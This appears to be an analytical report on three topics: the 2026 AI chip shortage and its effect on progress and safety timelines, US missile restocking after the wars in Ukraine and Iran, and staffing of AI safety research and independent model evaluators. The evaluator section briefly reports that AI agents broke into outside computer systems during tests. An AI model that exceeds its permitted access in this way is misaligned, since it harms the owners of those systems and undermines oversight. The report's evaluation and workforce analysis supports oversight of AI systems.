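Dividing the model's cost equation by the cost of the same compute without any hurry gives a multiple of

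((1 + *ax*)^*k* − 1) / (*kax*)

Here *x* is the compute that the world adds in a year, as a fraction of what it already has. The timescale *a*, in years, reflects how long supply takes to adjust, and the exponent *k* sets how steeply costs rise. Epoch AI uses a default timescale of two years and a default exponent of 4, but also allows timescales of one to four years and exponents of 3 to 5. The table gives the cost multiple at the defaults and at both ends of those ranges.

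| Yearly additions as a share of existing compute | Mildest (1 year, exponent 3) | Default (2 years, exponent 4) | Harshest (4 years, exponent 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 3.8 | 24 |
| 100% | 2.3 | 10 | 156 |
| 150% | 3.3 | 21 | 560 |

These settings are assumptions. Epoch AI based the timescale on a study of 635 fab projects from 1990 to 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production. Wei's figure of three to five years for a new TSMC fab, including the ramp to full output, suggests that the default could be too short. There is even less evidence for the exponent. Economists often assume that costs for ordinary capital rise with the square of investment, and Epoch AI chose a higher exponent because the AI chip supply chain is harder to expand.

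*GATE* also assumes that 30% of compute wears out each year, a figure taken from chip failures in a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. For compute to grow 2.5-fold a year despite those losses, additions must run at an annual rate of about 120% of the existing stock. Under *GATE*'s default settings, adding compute that fast costs 14 times the unhurried price. The multiple is about 3 under the mildest settings and about 285 under the harshest.

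These multiples cannot be tested cleanly because nobody knows what buyers would pay if they were not in a hurry. But TSMC was planning to raise wafer prices by only 5–10% for 2027, and even the steepest rise in chip rents was less than threefold. One reason prices did not rise more may be that TSMC rations its customers, so the shortage leads partly to longer waits rather than higher prices. The general shape of the curve is plausible, but it cannot be used to estimate what another million accelerators would have cost in 2026.

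### Better algorithms as a substitute

Developers can also get more from the chips they have. *GATE* measures this using effective compute, which is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. Better algorithms are especially valuable during a shortage because they raise the effective compute of every chip already in a data centre, while a better chip design improves only the chips made afterwards.

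The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at two- to sixfold a year. If efficiency improves threefold in a year and hardware grows 2.5-fold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold. If a shortage cuts hardware growth to 1.5-fold, effective compute still grows 4.5-fold, and its doubling time increases from about four months to about five and a half.

Developers can also use more compute for training to reduce the compute needed for serving. Epoch AI cites estimates that a tenfold increase in training compute can replace a 10- to 100-fold increase in the compute a model needs each time it runs, within limits. At the lower estimate, a developer that uses 10 units of compute for training and 60 for serving customers could instead train a smaller model with 20 units and serve it at the same quality with 30, freeing 20 units overall. This saves compute only for a model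 with many users.

But researchers need chips to find better algorithms. They test ideas in experiments, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If a shortage takes compute away from research, algorithmic gains will slow too, and the 4.5-fold figure above will be too high.

### Has progress slowed?

Progress in AI capabilities did not slow on the broadest available measure, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The best score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

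That result counts against any claim that the shortage halted progress, but it is very little help in estimating what developers would have achieved with more chips. Suppose the score rises by the same amount each time effective compute doubles. With effective compute growing 7.5-fold a year, a rise of 14 points a year is about 5 points per doubling. Twice as many chips might then have raised the score by 21 points instead of 16, or produced the same models about four months sooner. Nobody can measure that difference from the trend, because there is no AI industry with more chips to compare it with.

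The index also tracks the best models, whose developers were among the last to run short of chips. Total compute kept growing quickly throughout, even though buyers wanted more. A model released in September 2026 depends on chips that its developer ordered well before, so the shortage of 2026 could still affect the models of 2027.

### Whether the shortage gives safety work more time

Some safety work takes the same amount of time however fast AI progresses. Researchers have to design a test, run it, argue about the results and persuade a developer to act. Slower hardware growth could give them longer to do this before more dangerous systems arrive. If a dangerous ability required 100 times today's effective compute, developers would reach it in 2.3 years at 7.5-fold annual growth and in 3.1 years at 4.5-fold annual growth, giving safety researchers about nine more months.

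A nine-month delay would help a safety team that already has staff and a plan, but the chips on order will arrive whether or not the safety work is ready. Their delivery dates depend on fabs, memory plants and substations, and no one can extend the delay if an evaluation finds something alarming. A developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments also has a strong reason to use the chips as soon as they arrive.

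Late deliveries can also arrive together. A developer with 100,000 accelerators might expect to have 200,000 in January 2027 and 400,000 in January 2028. If the first delivery is a year late and the second is on time, the developer spends 2027 with 100,000 and then goes straight to 400,000. Safety researchers get an extra year with the weaker models instead of a year studying intermediate ones. Whether this helps safety research depends on how much they can learn from today's models about models trained on four times the compute.

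Scarcity also makes safety research more expensive, especially for groups outside the large developers. In early August, $100,000 paid for about 37,000 hours of H100 time, but a month later it paid for only about 30,500. Public support is small compared with industry spending. Congress approved $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to compute, for a year in which CNAS expected the largest cloud companies to invest about $690 billion. If rents stay at their lower late-November level, outside researchers will be able to afford more tests, but developers will also be able to train more models for them to test.

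## Replacing missiles used in Ukraine and Iran

Since 2022 the United States has twice had to replace large numbers of missiles, first after sending them to Ukraine and then after firing them in its war with Iran. Both times it secured funding much faster than it could get missiles. Some stocks recovered within months, while others may not recover until late 2030. Most of the difference comes from what the Pentagon had ordered before each war began.

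### Four missiles after 2022

*Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) compares four guided weapons that the US Army buys and that the US government sent to Ukraine. Officials or the manufacturer wanted to raise production of each weapon after Russia's invasion in February 2022.

| Weapon | Use | Orders before the invasion | Output, 2022 to 2024 |
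|---|---|---|---|
| Stinger | shoulder-fired, against low-flying aircraft | no US purchase for 18 years | new missiles not expected before mid-2026 |
| Javelin | shoulder-fired, against tanks | barely enough to keep the line open | up 14% |
| GMLRS | guided artillery rocket with a range of about 70 km | over 26,000 from 2017 to 2021 | up 40% |
| PAC-3 MSE | newest interceptor for the Patriot air-defence system | over 1,000 from 2015 to 2021 | up more than 100% |

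In 2022 the Army had full stocks of Stingers and was extending the life of old ones while it worked on a successor. The Pentagon placed an order within 20 days of receiving emergency funds on 1 May, and by the end of the month Raytheon, the manufacturer, had a $624 million contract.

But Raytheon could no longer buy several parts for the Stinger's seeker, which guides the missile to its target, and had to redesign them. Workers assemble Stingers by hand, and most who knew how had retired. Raytheon had restarted the line seven times for foreign customers, but those customers had supplied many of the scarce parts. An early estimate was that production would resume in 2023, but Raytheon and the Pentagon later expected the first missiles no earlier than mid-2026, four years after the order, so fast contracting shortened the wait only slightly.

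The Javelin production line was running in 2022, but it needed orders from foreign governments and other US services to reach the minimum rate that keeps it going. The manufacturer set out to double production. The Army ordered more than 2,000 missiles in May 2022 and signed a three-year contract worth up to $7 billion in 2023, but the rocket motor supplier could not keep up, and the line was short of workers and test equipment.

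Early in the war in Ukraine, the United States had given away about a third of its Javelins by one estimate, and would need roughly five years to replace them at the existing production rate. Doubling output would have cut that to two and a half years, but a 14% increase would have cut it only to 4.4 years. The United States later sent many more.

Loidolt gives GMLRS output in 2024 as 14,000 a month, but almost certainly meant 14,000 a year. The monthly figure would amount to 168,000 rockets a year, more than six times what the Army and its foreign partners had bought in the previous five years combined.

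The PAC-3 MSE is much more complex than a Javelin, yet its output grew fastest. The Army's programme office had scheduled redesigns in advance so that obsolete parts would not stop the line. Lockheed Martin began expanding its factory in 2019 and finished in late 2022. Before the invasion, the company planned to make 500 interceptors a year, and it reached 550 sooner than expected.

Rzeczpospolita's *USA mają problem. Rakiety PAC-3 MSE nie mogą powstać bez krytycznych dostaw* puts PAC-3 MSE output at about 300 a year in early 2022, but a rise of more than 100% to 550 implies a starting rate below 275. With either starting rate, Lockheed had planned roughly four-fifths of the increase before the war.

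### How earlier orders helped

The Pentagon announced in September 2024 that it had invested $5.3 billion in expanding munitions production, and listed large increases in output. Loidolt argues that the increases came mainly from orders and investments made before Russia invaded Ukraine. Regular orders give a manufacturer a reason to add capacity and keep its suppliers in business. They also reveal problems while there is still time to fix them.

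Before the war in Ukraine, the manufacturer of GMLRS rockets had bought a lifetime supply of a specialised guidance chip that was going out of production, and had started to bring in another maker of rocket motors. By 2021 the Army also had a list of parts that would soon become obsolete. Raytheon had made no comparable preparations for the Stinger, so it discovered many problems after the order arrived.

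Pentagon spending during the crisis doesn't explain the ranking. The Pentagon reported spending $755 million on the PAC-3 MSE, much less than the maximum value of the 2023 Javelin contract. The comparison is rough because these totals mix missile purchases with factory investment, but a lack of money clearly didn't hold the Javelin back.

Four cases are few enough to warrant caution, and Loidolt notes that he did not choose them at random. Two of the four had busy production lines before the war. If earlier orders made no difference, those two would still rank as the top two one time in six by chance.

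The study also covers output only up to 2024. A missile ordered in 2022 with a three-year lead time would not arrive until 2025, and new factories take longer, so most of the crisis spending had little chance to raise output by 2024. Loidolt accepts that it may do so later. PAC-3 MSE output kept growing, reaching 620 in 2025, according to Rzeczpospolita.

Expected demand could also explain part of the pattern. The Army bought Patriots because it thought it would need them, and Lockheed expanded its factory because it expected those orders to continue. Buying a few more Stingers each year might not have persuaded Raytheon to expand its factory, but it would probably have kept some assemblers employed and exposed the missing seeker parts earlier. The detailed histories of the four programmes are therefore better evidence for the argument than the ranking is.

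### Idle lines, obsolete parts and sole suppliers

Obsolescence is a persistent problem for missiles because they stay in service for decades, longer than commercial chips stay in production. When a chip is about to be discontinued, the missile manufacturer can buy enough to last the life of the missile, but this is expensive and doesn't work for parts that deteriorate in storage. Otherwise it has to redesign the component and retest the missile, which takes too long in a crisis.

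Many parts also have only one supplier. Loidolt cites a 2010s government study of 35 important munitions, which found that 98% of the critical components in the lower levels of their supply chains had a single supplier. If a missile has 50 such parts, and each supplier has an independent 1% chance of a serious interruption in any year, the chance that at least one part will fail to arrive is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

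Solid rocket motors are especially hard to replace because they have almost no commercial market, and by one estimate their makers depend on about 1,000 smaller suppliers. Motor shortages affected all four weapons in the study. Ordering more of every missile at once can therefore lengthen the queue for motors without producing many more missiles.

The Pentagon had already found these weaknesses after a mobilisation exercise in the early 1980s. It concluded that a six-month surge would yield almost no extra production, because parts were slow to arrive, equipment was scarce and some items had only one supplier.

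US defence cuts after the Cold War then removed much of the spare capacity. In 1993 William Perry, the deputy defence secretary, told defence executives to merge or diversify. The number of main aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to 5, according to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, and the remaining companies organised their factories for efficient peacetime production. Like memory makers after a glut, they had little reason to pay for capacity they did not expect to use.

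When the armed services need to save money, they often cut missile orders first. CSIS points out that a ship or aircraft operates for about 30 years and helps deter enemies by being visible, whereas a missile sits in a bunker until a war starts or its service life ends.

Loidolt recommends that the Pentagon buy parts with long lead times before it orders the missiles that will use them. This can shorten the wait for a missile, but the next slowest part then limits how much. For example, a hypothetical missile's slowest part takes 24 months to arrive, the next slowest takes 18, and assembly and testing take 12 months once every part has arrived. The missile therefore takes 36 months. Stockpiling the slowest part reduces that to 30 months, and the Pentagon would have to stockpile both parts to reduce it further.

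He also wants contracts that include an option to surge production, and exercises that test whether companies can do so. Without such tests, the Pentagon may learn about a missing part only after a war has started, as it did with the Stinger.

### JASSM and Tomahawk

The war with Iran began in February 2026, and US forces fought for 39 days before a ceasefire in April. By late July they were fighting again. CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, published in April, found that US forces had enough missiles to keep fighting Iran under any plausible scenario. The danger was a later war with China, which would use up missiles faster. American stocks had been too small for such a war even before 2026.

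In May, before fighting resumed, Park estimated when the stocks of seven important missiles would return to their prewar levels.

| Missile | Use | Back to prewar stock |
|---|---|---|
| PrSM | ground-launched, against land targets | within months |
| JASSM | air-launched, against land targets | several months to a year |
| SM-3 and SM-6 | ship-launched interceptors | early 2029 |
| THAAD | ground-launched interceptor for ballistic missiles | end of 2029 |
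| Patriot | ground-launched interceptor for missiles and aircraft | three years or more |
| Tomahawk | launched from ships and submarines, against land targets | late 2030 |

JASSM and Tomahawk are useful to compare because US forces used similar numbers of each (over 1,100 JASSMs and over 1,000 Tomahawks) and their lead times are similar. JASSMs in the 2027 budget start to arrive 42 months into their 53-month lead time. The first Tomahawks in the same budget should arrive in March 2030, 41 months after the fiscal year began in October 2026.

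The difference is in past orders. The Air Force bought nearly 500 JASSMs a year over the past decade, while purchases of Tomahawks averaged 86. With steady buying, the number of missiles on order at any time is

orders per year × years of waiting

| | JASSM | Tomahawk |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly purchases | nearly 500 | 86 |
| Wait for the first delivery | 42 months | 41 months |
| Missiles on order | about 1,750 | about 290 |
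| Used in the war by April | over 1,100 | over 1,000 |

When the war began, the Air Force therefore had more JASSMs on the way than it would use, while the Navy had fewer than a third of the Tomahawks it needed. A 53-month lead time does little harm if a buyer's earlier orders are already arriving.

These averages leave out recent changes. At 500 a year, replacing 1,100 JASSMs would take more than two years, so Park's shorter estimate depends on recent orders being larger than average. The JASSM factory already seems to be running at its surge rate, so a new emergency order could not speed up production much.

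For the Tomahawk, the average fits the official schedule quite well. In the 46 months from May 2026 to March 2030, deliveries of 86 a year would replace about 330 missiles, with 670 still to be replaced. The Navy has requested 785 in the 2027 budget. If they arrive evenly over the following year, the stock would recover after about ten months, around the start of 2031, which is close to Park's estimate of late 2030.

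Defense News quotes Mark Cancian of CSIS on the same delay: "What we're getting now are missiles that were funded in 2023." This year's emergency spending will mostly take effect at the end of the decade.

### How long Patriots will take to replace

The US had about 2,330 Patriot interceptors before the war, and CSIS has twice raised its estimate of how many were used since April 2026, as the fighting went on. Its April estimate was 1,060 to 1,430, according to Uncrowned Armory. Task & Purpose's *It could take the US military 3 years to restock its missile* reports that 759 to 827 were left by late July, which means US forces had used about 1,500 to 1,570. *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026) gave the latest estimate on 10 November, while President Trump was considering whether to resume the war. Rzeczpospolita reports it as 1,596 to 1,697.

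In May, Lockheed was making about 650 PAC-3 MSE interceptors a year. Half went to other countries, leaving about 325 for the United States. The time needed to replace the interceptors used is the number used divided by the number delivered each year.

| Estimate | Used | 325 a year | All 650 kept | Half of 2,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 1,060–1,430 | 3.3–4.4 years | 1.6–2.2 | 1.1–1.4 |
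| July | 1,503–1,571 | 4.6–4.8 years | 2.3–2.4 | 1.5–1.6 |
| November | 1,596–1,697 | 4.9–5.2 years | 2.5–2.6 | 1.6–1.7 |

The last column assumes that Lockheed has already reached its goal of 2,000 missiles a year, which it plans to do by the end of 2030. A more realistic estimate assumes 325 deliveries a year until May 2029, when Park expects the 3,203 Patriots in the 2027 budget to start arriving. In the two and a half years between the November estimate and that date, deliveries would replace about 810 missiles and leave a shortfall of roughly 780 to 890.

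If Lockheed is making 2,000 missiles a year by then and exporting half, the stock recovers about ten months later, in early 2030. If Lockheed has only doubled its current output, to 1,300 a year, the United States gets 650 a year and the stock recovers in the second half of 2030.

Cancian told Task & Purpose in the summer that replacement would take a little more than three years, close to the faster of these two paths, if Congress passed the 2027 defence budget. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, considered three years a minimum and expected replacement to take much longer.

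Even 325 a year may be too high for the next two years. US orders averaged 225 a year over the past decade. Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* cites analysts who say the Pentagon receives about 20 Patriots a month, or 240 a year. At that rate, the shortfall in May 2029 would be 1,000 to 1,100, and recovery on the slower path would take just over four years instead of nearly four.

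But the shortfall may already be smaller than the table implies. For its July figures, CSIS seems to have subtracted the missiles fired without adding those delivered since the war began. If it calculated its November figures the same way, about 200 replacements may already have arrived.

US officials told the *New York Times* that US forces had used more than 1,500 Patriots and had fewer than 1,700 left, according to the Arabic-language news site El Balad in December. The number used agrees with CSIS's, but the upper limit on what remains is about twice CSIS's estimate. The officials may have counted recent deliveries and older PAC-2 interceptors, up to 400 of which may survive. CSIS excludes the PAC-2s.

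All of these estimates assume that US forces stop firing the missiles. Between late July and 10 November, CSIS's estimate of the number used rose by 93 at the low end and 126 at the high end. That is a rate of 320 to 430 a year, about as many as the United States was receiving or more. Some of the rise may reflect better information rather than new use, but if US forces kept firing at that pace, the stock would not recover until output grew.

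Restoring stocks to their prewar level would not end the shortage either, because they were already low. In December 2025, General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, warned that stocks of Patriot and THAAD missiles would stay strategically low until 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*. Two months later, the United States went to war with Iran and used up most of its Patriots.

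### Capacity targets and output

President Trump said on 10 November that the United States was making more weapons than ever. Gulf News compared the claim with the contracts and found that most of the increase was in factories still under construction. The table combines Gulf News's figures with Park's from May.

| Missile | Made per year now | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE | about 650 | 2,000 |
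| THAAD | 96 | 400 |
| Tomahawk | under 200 | over 1,000 |
| SM-6 | about 125 | over 500 |

The Patriot target is ambitious but conceivable. Going from 620 missiles in 2025 to 2,000 in 2030 requires growth of about 26% a year, roughly the pace since 2022. But Lockheed had begun that earlier expansion in 2019, and this time it also needs many more parts.

Official capacity figures can be misleading. Park reports that Lockheed's surge rate with existing tools and buildings is 2,000 Patriots a year, yet the company does not plan to reach that rate until 2030. Hiring workers and clearing supplier shortages would explain some of the delay. Another possible reason is that the figure includes equipment Lockheed has ordered but not yet installed.

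A larger missile factory still depends on its suppliers. Solid rocket motors are the biggest constraint, according to Gulf News, and Northrop Grumman has become the second company to make them for the PAC-3. Lockheed is placing a $14.7 billion order with Boeing to triple production of seekers. The PAC-3 MSE also depends on a French supplier whose capacity is too small, according to Rzeczpospolita. If seeker production triples but the supply of French parts only doubles, missile output can at most double.

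Low orders can also limit production. Raytheon makes fewer than 200 Tomahawks a year mainly because the Navy ordered so few. For the THAAD interceptor, demand now exceeds production. The Army wants 857 in the 2027 budget, which would take nearly nine years to make at the current rate of 96 a year, even if no other country received any. At 400 a year, it would take just over two years.

Park's most optimistic projection assumes that companies reach their capacity targets and then produce at that level, and that the United States keeps every missile. He expects the new factories to raise deliveries over the next five to seven years.

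### Allies in the queue

Cancian told Task & Purpose that the White House could speed up replacement by sending all new Patriot and THAAD interceptors to US forces and making allies wait. Based on the figures in the Patriot table, keeping all 650 Patriots instead of half would cut the replacement time from about five years to two and a half.

Other countries would receive about 800 fewer Patriots over those two and a half years. American allies and partners have bought nearly 1,900 PAC-3 MSE interceptors since 2020, on top of more than 700 older ones. Ukraine and 17 other countries use the Patriot system. Ukraine has received more than 600 Patriots during its war, and President Volodymyr Zelensky was reportedly seeking another 300 by this winter to defend against Russian ballistic missiles.

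The Pentagon has started putting its own needs first. It had expected no new THAAD interceptors between August 2023 and April 2027, but its latest schedule shows deliveries throughout 2026, apparently because it moved ahead of foreign customers in the queue. Saudi Arabia ordered 360 THAAD interceptors in 2017 and has received only some of them. Japan may have to wait longer for its 400 Tomahawks, even though it has just finished modifying a destroyer to carry them.

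Making allies wait could also slow future production. Foreign orders helped keep the Javelin line open and made up part of the GMLRS purchases before 2022. Switzerland has threatened to buy a different air-defence system after learning that its Patriots might be late. If foreign customers leave, the United States will have to order more itself to keep the same factories busy.

### Substitutes and rationing

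Once US forces had destroyed much of Iran's air defence, they could fly closer to their targets and use cheaper weapons. A bomb with a satellite guidance kit costs less than $100,000, according to CSIS, while a JASSM cruise missile costs $2.6 million. Both accurately deliver a 1,000-pound payload. Using cheaper weapons is one reason US forces could hit more than 13,000 targets in 39 days without running out of long-range missiles.

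The cheaper bombs put aircraft and their crews in more danger because they have to fly much closer to enemy defences. *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows* (Fletcher, 2026) reports CSIS's warning that US forces may have to resort to weapons with ranges below 300 miles. That was acceptable over Iran, but China's defences are much stronger.

LUCAS, an American copy of Iran's Shahed drone, avoids that problem because it can fly about 500 miles and costs $35,000. But its warhead weighs only 40 pounds. Twenty-five LUCAS drones would carry the same 1,000 pounds as one JASSM for $875,000, about a third of the JASSM's price, although 25 small explosions may not destroy a target that requires a large one. The United States also had too few LUCAS drones to match Iran's salvos.

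Defence against ballistic missiles is harder to improvise. CSIS sees no good alternative to Patriot, THAAD and the Navy's Standard Missiles. Park notes in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that the Navy's ships were generally too far away to help. He warned that US and allied forces might have to take more risks with interceptions.

To illustrate what those risks could look like, suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting and 100 missiles are incoming. Firing two interceptors at each missile uses 200 and lets about 4 missiles through. Firing one at each uses 100 but lets about 20 through, five times as many. If the defenders have time to see whether the first shot hit before firing again, they can stop about 96 missiles with about 120 interceptors, but ballistic missiles may arrive too fast for that.

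In 1952, during the Korean War, the US Army rationed ammunition while production caught up. During the Kosovo war in 1999, the Pentagon converted nuclear cruise missiles to carry conventional warheads. Both measures gave the armed forces something to use before new munitions arrived, but the Pentagon could convert missiles only until it ran out of old ones.

In 2026 the Pentagon moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). This filled gaps far sooner than new production could, but it reduced stocks in the places the weapons came from. Even with these transfers, Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran in July because of a shortage of interceptors.

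## Recruiting and training AI safety staff

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025, at nearly 70 organisations. That figure comes from estimates for each organisation, based mostly on its website. It misses many university researchers who work on safety without using the label. It also includes only 85 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined, which is probably too few.

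A newer count of safety staff at the large developers, published in March by Olson (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, is much higher. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of her column, gives the total as roughly 373 people, or 3.4% of the staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI reportedly has about 200 of them and xAI two or three. Mentat notes that the counting method is undisclosed, so the total may include policy staff and content moderators as well as alignment researchers.

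Replacing the figure of 85 with 373 raises the field's total to about 900. The technical safety workforce has grown by about 21% a year, which doubles it every 3.6 years, while the compute sold each quarter has doubled every nine months. The number of safety staff doesn't need to grow as fast as compute, because the same test suite can run on a larger model. But more compute means more models, agents and experiments for each person to check.

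### Ways into the field

A doctorate is the slowest route into AI safety work and usually takes four to six years. Someone who started one this autumn will finish around 2031, about when an apprentice electrician who starts now will qualify.

Engineers can move into safety from other work much faster, especially inside a company. In late 2025, MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with working safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that AI companies fill most of the jobs that put safety research into production with their existing engineers, who already know the company's systems. Outsiders have a better chance at research jobs.

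Fellowships are the main way for outsiders to enter AI safety. MATS took 120 fellows and 100 mentors for its 12-week summer 2026 programme, its largest so far. Some fellows could stay with their mentors for another six months or more. The autumn programme lasted about ten weeks.

By early 2026, MATS had trained 446 fellows in four years and reported that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security. Its latest figure is 75% of those who took part before 2026. If that rate applies to all 446, MATS has supplied about 330 people to a field of perhaps 900, though some would have joined anyway. The placement rates are self-reported. MATS's 2025 alumni survey had only 123 respondents, and *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that they were mostly engaged and successful alumni.

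### Mentors, money or jobs

AI safety has plenty of entry-level candidates. Some fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and all fellowships together were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. That is more than twice the number of people doing technical safety work, so most graduates cannot find a job in the field unless it grows very quickly.

The people MATS interviewed said the field mainly lacked senior researchers who could supervise beginners. Each of these researchers can mentor only a few people before the quality drops, so organisations prefer to hire someone who needs little supervision, even when they can afford a larger team. MATS runs a training programme and so has an interest in how the field sees training, but an earlier survey of its alumni supports what the interviewees said. In that survey, 72% said mentorship provided much or most of the programme's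 value, and the less useful mentors were generally those with very little time.

The summer programme had 1.2 fellows per mentor. Training 1,000 people at once at that ratio would take more than 800 mentors, which is nearly the whole field.

Senior staff also take years to replace. Suppose 100 senior researchers each supervise one junior, juniors take four years to become senior, and equal numbers are in each year of training. Then 25 juniors become senior this year. If ten seniors leave, the net gain is 15. Giving each senior two juniors would raise the net gain to 40, provided the training didn't get worse.

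Some large organisations had enough supervisors but could not hire because of internal headcount limits. This is the easiest of these constraints to fix, because an AI developer with billions in revenue can choose to remove the limit.

Money seems to matter less for attracting fellows. Of the alumni MATS surveyed earlier, 30% would have taken part without a stipend. Money matters more for the groups that evaluate AI models, and most of these groups are non-profits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) who would pay for their work. AI developers can easily afford it, but an evaluator that depends on their fees has a reason to avoid upsetting them.

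### New demand for evaluators in 2026

Evaluators test AI models' abilities and behavior, and some also check a developer's safety procedures. After AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests in the summer, developers and lawmakers asked for many more evaluators.

| Who | What | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | a team from the non-profit METR works inside the company | since October 2026 |
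| OpenAI | agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | November 2026 |
| White House accord | six companies promise to use an outside auditor or evaluator | signed September 2026, voluntary |
| California | a registry of evaluators (AB 1405) and standards for their organisations | signed September 2026 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | annual independent audits | from 2028 |
| Massachusetts | annual audits, plus risk evaluations about every four months | still a bill |

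METR has six researchers at Anthropic, with company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, though the company may ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

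Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic by giving evaluators employee-level access.

Six people is a lot for these groups. In the 2025 count, METR had about 31 technical staff, Apollo had 19 and the UK government's AI Security Institute had 50, for a total of about 100. They have probably grown since, but they also have their own research to do. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for each developer to host several evaluation organisations with different expertise. If each of the six companies in the White House accord hosted three teams of six, they would need 108 people, which is more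 than the three organisations' combined technical staff in 2025.

The Massachusetts bill would add to the demand for evaluators. If each risk evaluation took as much work as Apollo's four-month stay at OpenAI, three a year would occupy six evaluators at each developer all year.

### Who could do the work by 2028

The Illinois audits may be the easiest to staff. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, explains that these audits measure a company against its own promises. After learning some basics about AI, an experienced security auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised or restricted access to a model as planned. Only a specialist can judge whether those tests would have revealed a dangerous ability, and the Massachusetts evaluations would need many more specialists.

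Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer both the technical questions and the related questions about corporate governance. A team can pair a machine-learning researcher with an auditor, which is probably quicker than training one person in both fields.

Rules on independence shrink the pool further. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Many of the people who know a developer's systems best used to work there and may own its shares, which they would have to sell before evaluating it. The AI Evaluator Forum would also exclude organisations that do significant other business with AI developers. That could rule out some large consultancies, which employ many auditors but also sell AI services.

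Lawmakers also worry about conflicts of interest. California assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The state's governor asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether to require embedded evaluators and whether to set standards for an adequate audit.

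New evaluators will also be learning a field with few settled methods. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, said it was very hard to ensure that results are informative about behaviour outside the test setting. A larger workforce can run more tests, but it will need experienced researchers to work out which tests are worth running.

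Someone who begins a year of training in January 2027 will be ready just as the Illinois requirement takes effect. A summer 2026 fellow with a six-month extension will finish sooner but may still need supervision, since MATS's interviewees said three months was often too short to tell whether someone could work independently. Anyone who starts a doctorate now will miss the first few years of audits.

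Sara Jacobs, a member of Congress, told Irwin that she and Don Beyer were drafting a bill under which the government would carry out some assessments while private organisations built up their capacity. But public bodies would have to recruit from the same small group of evaluators as private organisations, and every evaluator they hired from METR or Apollo would leave a vacancy there.

### Doubling the number of evaluators

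Suppose there are 100 evaluators, 10% leave each year, and the goal is to have 200 in two years. These numbers are assumptions, although 100 is close to the combined staff of METR, Apollo and the UK institute in 2025.

If training takes one year, a class of *G* people graduates at the end of each year. After one year there are 90 + *G* evaluators. A tenth of them then leave during the second year, and another class graduates, so the total is

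0.9 × (90 + *G*) + *G* = 81 + 1.9*G*

Setting this equal to 200 gives *G* = 62.6, or about 63 graduates a year. If training takes two years, only one class can finish in time. By then 81 of the original evaluators remain, so the class has to supply the other 119.

| | One-year training | Two-year training |
|---|---|---|
| People in training at a time | 63 | 119 |
| Evaluators after one year | 153 | 90 |
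| Evaluators after two years | 200 | 200 |
| Total graduates | 126 | 119 |

The longer course needs slightly fewer graduates, because none of them has had time to leave. But it needs almost twice as many training places at once, and the number of working evaluators falls for two years before it rises.

Longer training also takes more of the existing staff's time. If supervising a trainee takes a fifth of an evaluator's time, 119 trainees would take up the time of about 24 evaluators. Near the end of the second year, that would leave only 57 of the remaining 81 evaluators free to do evaluations. With one-year training, 63 trainees would take up the time of about 13 evaluators.

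Classes must be larger if more evaluators leave or fewer graduates take the jobs. If 20% leave each year instead of 10%, the number of trainees needed rises from 63 to 76 a year, or from 119 to 136 in a single class. If 10% leave but only 75% of graduates become evaluators, roughly MATS's placement rate for the whole safety field, the number needed is 84 a year, or 159 in a single class.

These numbers are all small compared with the 2,000 or more people who finish fellowships each year. The hard part is finding supervisors and paying for a longer apprenticeship than most fellowships provide. Keeping existing staff helps with both. If nobody left, one-year training would need only 50 graduates a year, and the evaluators who stayed could teach them.

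### Moving engineers from other teams

A developer can also reassign people it already employs. In early April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, because its new models were attractive to thieves and its staff were using many more AI agents. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. Most had returned by early summer, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which disclosed the move on 31 August.

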